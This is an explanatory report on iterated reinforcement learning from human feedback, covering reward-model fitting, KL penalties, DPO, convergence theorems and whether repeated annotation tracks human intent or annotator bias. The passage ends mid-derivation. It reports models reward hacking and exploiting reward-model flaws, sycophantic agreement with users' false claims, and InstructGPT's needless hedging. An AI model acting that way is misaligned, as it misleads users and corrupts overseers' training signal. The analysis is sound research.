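# Annotation and reinforcement learning as a feedback loop: do language models converge on human intent or on what annotators reward?

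## How human annotation and reinforcement learning feed each other

A language model produces text piece by piece, drawing each piece from a probability distribution over what could come next. It is first trained on an enormous amount of existing text, which makes it good at continuing documents. Answering questions helpfully is a different skill, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to teach it. Annotators, who may be paid raters, subject experts or ordinary users, compare answers that the model has produced. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly.

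The newly trained model writes the answers that annotators compare next, so the procedure forms a loop. Developers often deliberately repeat this loop several times, which is called iterated RLHF, and people disagree about what the model converges on. Some think each round brings it closer to human intent, meaning what the people concerned would endorse if they understood the answer and its consequences. Others think each round brings it closer to whatever annotators reward, which can differ from human intent because annotators approve an answer when they read it and seldom learn what came of it. Still others deny that there is a single human intent to reach.

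### One prompt, one round

Suppose someone asks for help in understanding how US presidential elections work. The question comes from an evaluation set that Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used at the AI company Anthropic. The developer draws two answers from the policy, which is the usual term for the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. One answer admits ignorance and suggests a web search. The other runs to several fluent paragraphs on the Electoral College, opens by claiming to have found its information on a government website, and gets the numbers wrong: it gives the total number of electors as 270, when there are 538 and 270 is the majority needed to win. (In the real evaluation set people wrote these answers by hand. Imagine here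 that the policy produced them.)

An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one, using the developer's written guidelines. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer together make up one item of preference data. Anthropic told its annotators that lying isn't helpful, but otherwise let them interpret helpfulness for themselves.

From many thousands of such items the developer fits a reward model, usually a copy of a language model whose last layer now outputs one number, the reward $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The link between that number and the annotators' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

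$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the two rewards are equal, each answer should win half the time. A lead of 1 predicts a win rate of 73%, a lead of 2 predicts 88%, and a lead of 3 predicts 95%. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the model puts answer A ahead of answer B by 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the annotator picks A and 1.31 when the annotator picks B.

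Only differences in reward have meaning here. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that adding the same amount to every reward leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Comparisons can therefore show that one answer is better than another without showing that either is good.

Next the developer trains the policy to earn a high reward. Left unchecked, this training can carry the policy into strange text that happens to score well, so the objective usually includes a charge for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model as it stood before this stage:

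$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how much likelier the policy makes an answer than the reference did. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

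$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the objective is $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The optimal policy therefore multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, then normalizes. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, and the probabilities of the other answers rise or fall according to their rewards.

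How far the policy moves depends heavily on $\beta$. Suppose the reference gives the honest "I don't know" 90% of the time and a wrong but fluent answer 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the wrong answer higher by 1. The optimal policy then gives the wrong answer 23% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 99.96% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. If the penalty is weak enough, a modest error in the reward can make the policy give the wrong answer almost every time. Repeated rounds of training can weaken the penalty further. If a developer uses each round's policy as the reference for the next and keeps the rewards the same, the exponents add, so ten rounds at a given $\beta$ have the same optimum as one round at a tenth of that $\beta$.

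Real training only approximates this optimum. The algorithm in most early pipelines was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples answers, scores them and nudges the policy toward the better ones in small steps. A cruder alternative is best-of-N selection: draw N answers, keep the one with the highest reward, and either show it to the user or fine-tune the policy on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model altogether. Solving the formula above for the reward gives

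$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and since the last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. The developer can then fit the policy straight to the annotators' choices. DPO still assumes, as Liu and colleagues stress, that a single score per answer explains those choices, so it saves machinery without escaping the assumption.

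The round ends when the new policy's answers go back to annotators. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical survey of the method, gives the usual reason for another round. The reward model was trained on answers from an early and rather poor policy, few of which were good, so its scores become unreliable on the better answers the improved policy now produces.

### Where the signal can fail

Annotators try to judge answers by what people want, a reward model learns from those judgments, and the policy is trained to score well on the reward model. The wrong answer about the Electoral College could come to be favored at any of these three steps, and each would need a different fix.

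The wrong answer could win because the annotator prefers it. It reads well and names a source, and checking the number of electors takes time that the job may not pay for. A reward model that predicts this choice perfectly will reward the same mistake. This is annotator error, a difference between what annotators say and human intent. Bai and colleagues did not expect their annotators to do much fact-checking, and found that they often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, even though a dead link is one of the easiest falsehoods to detect.

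Sometimes the guidelines are at fault rather than the annotators. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had instructed annotators to reward epistemic humility. The annotators also had to guess at intent, since most of the prompts came from customers they never met.

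Suppose the annotators know their civics and pick the honest answer. The reward model may still score the fluent one higher, perhaps because long, well-organised answers won most of the comparisons in its training data. This difference between the model's score and what annotators would say is reward-model error. Anthropic's reward models did score the wrong answer in this pair much higher. Bai and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliarity, because the models had trained only on machine-written answers and a person wrote this one. That is plausible, but the dead links are also consistent with the reward models having learned quite accurately what these annotators liked. Deciding between the two explanations would require showing the pair to the annotators, because the score alone is not enough.

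The third failure doesn't require any misjudgement of this pair. Imagine a reward model that ranks it and nearly every other pair in the data correctly, but gives an undeserved point to any answer that opens by naming a government website. Few answers in the data open that way, so the flaw barely lowers the model's measured accuracy. Policy training then raises the probability of whatever scores well, and before long most answers open that way, so the reward model now overscores most answers even though it hasn't changed.

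To test whether policies learn to exploit the reward model they are trained against, Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained policies against one model and scored them with both. The scores agreed at first but diverged after roughly 150,000 training samples, with the model used in training giving the higher scores. They call the experiment inconclusive because both reward models could share a weakness that the second would also miss.

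The literature uses "reward hacking" and "overoptimisation" loosely, so this report defines both. Reward hacking is scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. It covers all three cases, including the one in which the answer persuades the annotator. Overoptimisation is narrower. It means optimising a proxy reward past the point where the gold reward, which the experiment treats as the truth, begins to fall. This decline is regular enough that later researchers fitted scaling laws to it. The choice of gold reward affects what an experiment can detect. For example, an answer with a dead link that annotators like counts as a success if the gold reward is fresh annotator judgements, but as a failure if it comes from people who click on the link.

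### How developers have run the loop

Before this loop was applied to chatbots, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to train simulated robots and players of Atari video games. While the policy acted, people compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of its recent behavior, and the reward model was updated on their choices. With about 700 comparisons, performance on the robot tasks came close to that of ordinary reinforcement learning. The Atari runs used 5,500 comparisons and had more mixed results. To allow for some annotator error, the researchers assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random.

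They also tried gathering all the comparisons at the start, with poor results. On the game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to rallies that endlessly repeated the same sequence. They concluded that feedback has to continue while the policy changes. However, the labels in this test came from a program that knew the true game score, so the experiment isolates the second and third failures and does not test the first. It is good evidence that stale labels do harm, but it does not show whether fresh labels from fallible people would fix the problem.

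InstructGPT brought the method to a general-purpose language model. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for supervised training, then ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons, and the reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues note that the cycle of comparison and training can be repeated indefinitely. However, most of their comparisons used answers from the supervised model and only some used answers from policies already trained by reinforcement learning, so the best-known example of RLHF is weak evidence about the effects of repeating the cycle.

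Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran the full loop between annotation and reinforcement learning. They began with about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness on answers from an initial model, then added about 54,000 on answers selected by an early reward model, usually as the best of 16. For about five weeks after that, they retrained reward models and policies roughly weekly and had annotators compare answers from the new policies, which gave another 22,000 comparisons. To test whether fresh data helped beyond adding more data, they trained two policies on equally large datasets, one from the initial model alone and one mixed from all three stages. Annotators clearly preferred the second policy. The KL penalty had little effect in these runs, because its coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence was usually below 100, so it usually lowered the reward by less than 0.1.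 Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary.

However, their final reward model predicted annotators' choices 74% of the time on comparisons from the first stage, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. Better answers are harder to tell apart, and reward models do worse on close comparisons. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, reports that its helpfulness reward model matched annotators on 81% of helpfulness pairs where they called one answer significantly better, but on 55% where they called the difference negligible or were unsure, which is little better than chance. If each round produces more of these close pairs, its labels carry less information than those of the round before.

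Meta ran the loop on the largest scale that any developer has documented. Its annotators wrote prompts, compared answers from two variants of the model and delivered 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Meta used these to train five successive versions. According to *Llama 2*, annotators labelled the newest model's answers before each new version because a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade without them. Meta used best-of-N selection for the first versions and added PPO only at the end. The third version was worse at writing rhymes than earlier versions, apparently because it had trained only on samples from the version just before it. Adding the best samples from all earlier rounds fixed this. For the next generation, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta ran six rounds with new annotations in each. It trained the reward model on all the preference data collected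 so far but ran DPO on only the latest batches.

The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data at OpenAI agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), found 72% agreement among its annotators. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues themselves call this figure poor, though it compares two different groups and they had not selected workers for agreement.

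These agreement rates are easy to confuse with win rates on the Bradley–Terry scale. If an answer leads by 1 and wins 73% of comparisons, two annotators who choose independently will agree on it only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). Agreement of 73% corresponds to a typical lead of about 1.6, if all pairs are equally hard. The rates also don't explain why people disagree. In the summary project, taking the majority verdict of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, as one would expect if part of the disagreement were carelessness or chance. Researchers in that project agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. The discussion may have uncovered a standard they already shared, or it may have created one. It would be hard to tell which from InstructGPT's data, because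 most of its comparisons had only one annotator, to save money.

### What developers still collect and publish

Companies have published less about their human preference data since 2023. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the documentation of six model families from five companies (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) using ten questions, including one about the volume of human preference data. It found no figure for Gemini, Gemma or Qwen, for OpenAI's models from GPT-4 onward, or for any Anthropic model after the company's 2022 work. The largest count in the survey is Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. Chalkidis finds that most of the useful detail comes from the early papers, while newer reports concentrate on benchmark results and new capabilities.

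Developers still collect human preference data. In its May 2025 documentation for Claude 4, Anthropic states, much as it did for Claude 3, that it uses data-work platforms whose workers, among other tasks, select preferred model outputs for training. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (a textbook, current to 2026, that shares its title with Liu and colleagues' survey), describes an active market for this data. A smaller contract costs around half a million dollars and might deliver weekly batches for six weeks, with the early ones used largely for calibration. Developers want labels on answers from their own current models, so the feedback loop continues. But AI models now supply some of the judgements that people used to make, and Lambert writes that nobody outside the companies knows the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models. Public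 documents therefore don't show whether the total volume of human comparisons has risen or fallen since Llama 2.

Very little of the data is open. Among the six families, Chalkidis found one published set, Anthropic's from 2022, with about 160,000 comparisons. Meta's private collection was roughly four times as large as that set and OpenAI's two earlier public sets (on summaries and long-form question answering) combined. Lambert reports that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it; the largest recent releases are the HelpSteer sets from the chipmaker Nvidia. Outsiders can thus study the loop in small replicas, a few old datasets, and what developers choose to report, and most of the evidence on where the loop leads comes from one of these sources.

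### Converge to what, over which rounds, judged by whom

Three judgements of the same answer can differ: $r_t$, the reward model's score in round $t$; $a$, what the annotators would say on reading it; and $h$, what the people concerned would say if they understood the answer and its consequences. The difference between $r_t$ and $a$ is reward-model error, and the difference between $a$ and $h$ is annotator error. The loop has settled when a reward model trained on fresh labels no longer changes the policy. This can happen when $r_t$ equals $a$ but both are still far from $h$. On the third view, there may be no single $h$.

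The documented runs are short, lasting about five weeks at Anthropic, five versions for Llama 2, and six rounds for Llama 3. Any claim about where the process ends is therefore an extrapolation from short runs. Bai and colleagues warn that their pool of annotators changed during the project and probably improved, which makes it harder to attribute the gains to iteration alone.

The main evidence offered for the success of both InstructGPT and Anthropic's models was that annotators preferred their outputs. Such a test can show that $r_t$ is approaching $a$, but it cannot measure the distance from $a$ to $h$. OpenAI's extra annotators do little to change that, since they were recruited through the same vendors. Ouyang and colleagues did, however, have annotators put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because "this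 is what we really care about".

Even if annotators misjudge each particular answer by the same amount in every round, the policy's answers change. Training could move the policy toward answers where annotators' judgments match intent, or toward answers they overrate. The question is whether the average gap between $a$ and $h$, over the answers the policy gives, shrinks or grows from round to round, as measured by someone other than the annotators whose choices trained the policy.

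## The case that repeated annotation converges on what people want

The optimistic argument is that repeated annotation corrects the reward model errors that training exploits. A reward model learns from a finite set of comparisons, so its scores are most reliable on answers like those in the set. Training then pushes the policy toward anything that scores well, including answers that score well only by accident. But each new round of annotation covers the answers the policy has just learned to give. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, annotators see it often, and the next reward model learns a more accurate score. Repeated rounds should therefore bring the policy close to the best one.

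In the earlier example, a reward model gives an undeserved point to answers that open by naming a government website. Once training has made that opening common, many answers in the next batch of comparisons have it. If annotators don't care about the opening, an answer that has it will win only half its comparisons against equally good answers that lack it, and the refitted reward model drops the point. The labels can't correct the error if both answers in every pair name a government website, because the undeserved point then cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula.

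Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, defend the starting premise by arguing that no finite dataset covers all possible prompts and answers, and that a policy in training soon produces answers outside the data. Reward models also err on close pairs of familiar answers, but an optimist can reply that picking the slightly worse of two nearly equal answers matters little, at least by the annotators' own measure.

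### What fresh labels miss

Write $a$ for the reward that explains the annotators' choices, $J_a(\pi)$ for a policy's average reward under $a$ minus the KL charge, and $\pi_a$ for the policy that maximises $J_a$. In round $t$ the developer has only an estimate, $r_t$, and trains the policy $\pi_t$ that is optimal for that estimate. Xiong and colleagues show that the shortfall is

$$J_a(\pi_a) - J_a(\pi_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r_t - a] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_a}[a - r_t] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_a \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

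The expectation over $\pi_t$ is how much the reward model overrates the current policy's answers, and labels on fresh outputs provide direct evidence about it. The expectation over $\pi_a$ is how much the reward model underrates the answers the best policy would give. The current policy may almost never give those answers, in which case annotators don't see them and their low scores aren't corrected. The simple argument for convergence addresses only overrated answers.

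Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that this can stall the loop for a very long time, using an example with only two possible answers. They analyse online DPO, which fits the policy to all comparisons so far, draws two new answers from it, asks an annotator to compare them, and repeats. The reference policy in the example almost never gives the better answer, so annotators can keep labelling new pairs without ever seeing it. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is some fixed probability that every policy in the first $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds falls short of the optimum by at least 1/8. With one comparison per round, that is about 134,000 comparisons when $\beta$ is 0.01 and 36 billion when it is 0.005.

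### A convergence theorem in full

The standard remedy is exploration, which means deliberately showing annotators answers whose value is still uncertain. Xiong and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for a loop that explores. They assume the following:

1. Prompts come independently from one fixed distribution.
2. The annotators' reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and answer, $a(x,y) = \langle \theta^*, \phi(x,y)\rangle$. The feature vector has length at most 1 and the weight vector has length at most $B$.
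3. Annotators choose between two answers with the Bradley–Terry probabilities for that reward.
4. For any reward of this form, the developer can compute the optimal policy exactly.
5. In each round one answer in every pair comes from the optimal policy for the current reward estimate. The other comes from a second policy, which the developer picks to differ from the first where the estimate is most uncertain, without straying further than the information is worth.

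The developer chooses a target error $\varepsilon$ and collects $d/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons per round, where $\gamma = 1/(2 + e^{B} + e^{-B})$. After roughly $d \log d$ rounds, with high probability, at least one round $t$ has produced a policy for which

$$J_a(\pi_a) - J_a(\pi_t) \;\lesssim\; \varepsilon - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_a \,\|\, \pi_t)\right]$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. The total number of comparisons is about $d^2/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$, up to logarithms.

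The left side can't be negative, because $\pi_a$ is the best policy by definition. The divergence on the right is therefore at most of order $\varepsilon/\beta$, so the policy itself approaches $\pi_a$ rather than only matching its score. The factor $\gamma$ is the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at a lead of $B$. When one answer nearly always wins, the curve is flat and each choice gives little information about the size of the lead, so learning large rewards takes many comparisons. The guarantee holds for at least one round, but not necessarily the last, so the procedure ends by choosing among all the policies on a validation set.

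With 100 features, $B = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about 26 million comparisons, roughly 18 times what Meta collected for Llama 2. Bounds like this cover the worst case and leave out constants, so they are a better guide to how the number of labels needed grows (halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples it) than to how many a developer would have to buy.

### Why online data needs less coverage

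If the developer must instead collect every comparison before training starts, the data has to include answers like those the best policy would give, which nobody knows in advance. Xiong and colleagues also prove a guarantee for fixed datasets, using a cautious estimate that marks down answers whose reward is uncertain, but the guarantee weakens as the best policy's answers differ more from those in the data.

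A developer who keeps collecting annotations can start with poor coverage and improve it, because each new policy produces answers closer to the ones that matter. The process ends because informative comparisons run out. A comparison is informative when its two answers differ in a direction of feature space that earlier comparisons barely covered. With $d$ features there are only $d$ independent directions, so the number of highly informative comparisons grows roughly in proportion to $d$, regardless of how many answers are possible.

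In a middle case, the starting data already covers the best policy's answers fairly well. The second answer in each pair can then come from the reference policy, with no special search for uncertainty. The guarantee also assumes that the starting data is about as large as the data that annotators add later. Xiong and colleagues think this balance is realistic for language models and point to Llama 2, where Meta began with about 1.5 million open-source comparisons and added a similar number of its own. But a large dataset can still have poor coverage, and they note that coverage is sparser for language models because training can move the policy so far from the initial model.

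Xie and colleagues do not assume a linear reward. They assume that the class of policies contains the optimal one, that no policy in it departs too far from the reference, and that the class has low coverability. Coverability is the smallest factor $C$ for which some distribution over answers gives every answer at least $1/C$ as often as any policy in the class does. In the example with two answers, an even split gives $C = 2$. If the reference policy gives the better answer once in a million times, it covers that answer only to within a factor of about a million. The amount of data needed depends on the larger factor for a fixed dataset drawn from the reference policy, and on the smaller one for a loop that explores. The proof requires only that the even split exists, so the loop does not have to find it.

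Xie and colleagues' algorithm adds one term to the DPO loss, which discourages the policy from repeating answers sampled from the reference policy. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, it needs a number of comparisons proportional to $C/\varepsilon^2$, again up to logarithmic factors. However, $C$ is not guaranteed to be small for a real language model. The only bound that always holds is the number of possible answers, which is enormous, but they note that $C$ can be much smaller when the policies in the class resemble one another.

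### How fast the loop can converge

Newer results measure regret, the total shortfall over all rounds, when each round is a single comparison. In classical problems of this type, regret over $T$ rounds grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lowers this to $\log T$ when the learner observes rewards directly. Ignoring constants, regret after a million rounds is then about 14 instead of 1,000.

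Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, get the same rate from comparisons without deliberate exploration. Their learner fits a reward to the labels collected so far, adopts the optimal policy for that reward, and compares one answer from that policy with one from the reference policy. They also cover preferences that no single score explains, where the target is an equilibrium between two competing policies.

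Greedy sampling works here because the KL penalty keeps the optimal policy close to the reference policy, which is also partly why convergence is quick. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an optimal policy gives each answer at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times as often as the reference does, and at least $e^{-1/\beta}$ times as often. The reference therefore already gives every answer that the optimal policy gives, and simple sampling will eventually find it. With $\beta = 1$ the factor is 2.7, so an answer that the reference gives 1% of the time can reach 2.7% at most.

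The newest of these bounds is in *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026). Earlier bounds included the eluder dimension, which measures how long a learner that fits all past observations can keep mispredicting new ones, and which can be very large for flexible models. Wang and colleagues' bound on regret for greedy sampling omits this term and grows with a small power of $\log T$, both for direct rewards and for Bradley–Terry comparisons. They assume that the true reward belongs to a known finite class and that the reference policy gives every answer with some positive probability. For direct rewards, their bound contains the factor $e^{2/\beta}/\beta$, which is about 7 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 5 billion when $\beta$ is 0.1. They find that explicit exploration has the better guarantee once the penalty is weak.

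These results are consistent with the stalled loop of Xie and colleagues. With a strong penalty, the loop needs no exploration but can't move far from where it began, while a weak penalty allows large improvements but makes the guarantee depend on exploration. Anthropic's 2022 runs used a penalty coefficient of 0.001, which is so weak that the guarantee for greedy sampling is nearly meaningless. Developers get some variety by comparing models from different stages of training or by sampling at different levels of randomness. Xiong and colleagues treat such methods as rough substitutes for the second policy in their theorem, because nobody has an exact measure of uncertainty for a large neural network.

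### Choosing favorites and retraining on them

Convergence can happen without a reward model. The image generator Midjourney shows four pictures for each request, and the user asks for a larger version of the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB consists of pictures that users picked this way, and future models may train on it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when this repeats. In each round, people see $K$ samples from the current model and pick one with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options. The next model trains only on the picks, with no penalty and no examples of what people rejected.

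When $K$ is very large, one round changes the model's distribution $p_t$ to

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\, \frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

This is the RLHF optimum with $\beta = 1$ and the previous model as reference, so $t$ rounds amount to RLHF from the initial model with $\beta = 1/t$. For any $K \geq 2$, the average of $e^r$ rises each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of $e^r$, so improvement stops only when everything the model produces has the same reward. The main theorem is that the model converges to its initial distribution restricted to the highest-reward outputs, assuming that the initial model gives those outputs positive total probability and that each new model fits the picks perfectly.

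Suppose a model answers the question about presidential elections with "I don't know" 60% of the time, a detailed correct answer 30% of the time and a brief correct answer 10% of the time. People like both correct answers equally and prefer them to "I don't know" by 1. With many candidates per choice, one round changes the shares to 36%, 48% and 16%. After five rounds they are 1%, 74% and 25%, and in the limit they are 0%, 75% and 25%. The correct answers keep their original 3-to-1 ratio because people don't prefer one over the other.

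Convergence reduces diversity. If people prefer the brief answer by just 0.1, it eventually becomes the only answer the model gives, and after 50 rounds it makes up 98% of the correct answers. Ferbach and colleagues saw a similar narrowing when they retrained an image generator for ten rounds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the picture showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in any class, the proportions of the classes still became increasingly unequal. Mixing real pictures into each round kept the classes roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

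*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the theorem to people whose preferences differ. It adds a random term, $\epsilon$, to each answer's reward to represent variation between and within people, and the model converges to the answers with the highest average of $e^{r+\epsilon}$. If $\epsilon$ varies in the same way for every answer, these are the same answers as before. If it varies more for some answers than for others, which the theorem allows only for very large $K$, answers that some people love have an advantage because the exponential gives high scores extra weight. For example, an answer that everyone scores at 1 has an average of 2.7, while an answer that 40% of people score at 2 and 60% at 0 has an average of 3.6. The second answer wins, although its mean score is lower and most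 people like it less. The theorem assumes that $\epsilon$ is drawn separately for each candidate, as if a different person had scored each one, so it only roughly describes one person with settled tastes choosing among four answers.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that, without outside data, an arbitrarily small error in the reward can move the limit to an entirely different set of answers if other answers score almost as well as the best ones. In the example above, a change of 0.1 in favor of brevity moved three quarters of the probability. They show that enough data from a fixed reference distribution prevents this. More than half of the training data must come from the reference when people choose between two candidates, and more than three quarters when they choose among four. With two candidates and 75% reference data, a reward error of up to 0.1 shifts at most 2.5% of the probability,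 however long the loop runs. The limit is then a compromise between what people pick and what the reference contains. It is not known whether the loop converges with less reference data and a finite number of candidates.

### From the annotators' reward to human intent

The limit in all these theorems depends on the reward behind annotators' choices. Xiong and colleagues call it the ground-truth reward, but "ground truth" here means only that it generates the labels. If annotators' reward for the wrong answer about the Electoral College is 1 higher than for the right one, the optimal policy under that reward gives the wrong answer more often than the reference policy does, and more rounds of annotation bring the trained policy closer to that optimum.

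To call the limit human intent, the optimist needs a further premise: annotators must rank answers as the people concerned would if they understood them, and by similar margins. The premise doesn't have to hold exactly. Let $h$ be the reward that expresses intent and $\pi_h$ the best policy by that reward. Putting $h$ in place of $a$, and $a$ in place of $r_t$, in the earlier formula gives the price of pursuing the annotators' reward:

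$$J_h(\pi_h) - J_h(\pi_a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_a}[a - h] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_h}[h - a] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_h \,\|\, \pi_a)$$

If $a$ and $h$ never differ by more than 0.1, the loss is at most 0.2. Small errors therefore cause only small losses, even when they move the limit entirely, as Zhao and colleagues show they can, because the new answers are nearly as good as the old ones. But $r_t$ doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more labels from the same annotators doesn't reduce this loss.

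One reason to expect a small loss is that many mistakes are careless and average out. If each annotator independently has a 60% chance of picking the better answer, a majority of 101 annotators picks it about 98% of the time. Zhao and colleagues reach a similar result for the whole loop when the variation is the same for every answer. But averaging doesn't help when the errors favor the same wrong answer. If each annotator has a 60% chance of picking a fluent wrong answer, the majority picks it about 98% of the time.

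Another reason is that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. Xie and colleagues give the example of proofs and programs, which people can often check even when they can't write them. They suggest that a model could gradually surpass what people can do themselves by repeatedly proposing answers for them to label. This argument is strongest where checking is easy and annotators have time to do it.

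Developers can also improve the labels by rewriting the guidelines between rounds when they notice a habit like InstructGPT's hedging. The loop makes flaws in the guidelines easier to notice because training exaggerates them. But new guidelines change the annotators' reward, which the theorems assume is fixed. The older labels then reflect guidelines the developer has abandoned.

Expert annotators would know that there are 538 electors and would reject the wrong answer. They cost more, so a developer may have to accept more reward-model error in exchange for less annotator error. Even a doctor who approves medical advice doesn't learn whether the patient could follow it. Annotators also aren't always representative of the people concerned. Ferbach and colleagues cite a warning in one image dataset's documentation that most of the people who rated its pictures were from Western, educated,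 industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

The formula averages $a - h$ over the answers that $\pi_a$ gives and $h - a$ over the answers that $\pi_h$ gives. Both sets of answers may be very different from those that annotators saw in the first round. Annotators' good judgement on the initial model's answers is therefore weak evidence for the premise, and testing it would require measuring annotator error again on the answers that training produces.

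## The case that the loop drifts toward what annotators reward

Pessimists think the mistakes that matter are biases annotators share, because many people prefer answers that agree with them or look thorough. Careless mistakes, which the optimistic case allows for, cancel out when enough annotators judge the same kind of answer. With a shared bias, more labels measure it more precisely without removing it, and training then amplifies it.

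Suppose annotators compare an answer that agrees with a user's false claim with one that corrects it, and 55% choose the answer that agrees. After 100 comparisons, a developer could easily mistake the result for an even split, since the standard error is 5 percentage points. After 10,000, the standard error is half a point and the preference for agreement is clear. Nothing in the labels marks this preference as a mistake, so the reward model learns it along with everything else that annotators like.

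Researchers have developed this argument most fully for sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Sycophancy led OpenAI to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025.

### How training enlarges a lean

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives how much a given reward changes any behavior of the policy. In that paper, a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimisation, the reverse of the usual convention. Below, $\beta$ is still the KL coefficient, so a larger $\beta$ means weaker optimisation.

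Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if the answer agrees with the false claim in the prompt and 0 if it corrects it. The formula for the optimal policy gives its rate of agreement, with $Z(x)$ written out as the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g\, e^{r/\beta}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]}$$

Subtracting the reference policy's own rate leaves a covariance:

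$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\right)}{Z(x)}$$

Agreement becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with the exponentiated reward $e^{r/\beta}$ across the reference policy's answers. If the reference policy agrees with probability $p$, this covariance equals $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)$, where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing and correcting answers. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the policy almost always agrees or almost always corrects, so a policy that reliably corrects some error changes little in one round, even if the reward favors agreement.

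When optimisation is weak, $e^{r/\beta}$ is approximately $1 + r/\beta$, and the formula reduces to

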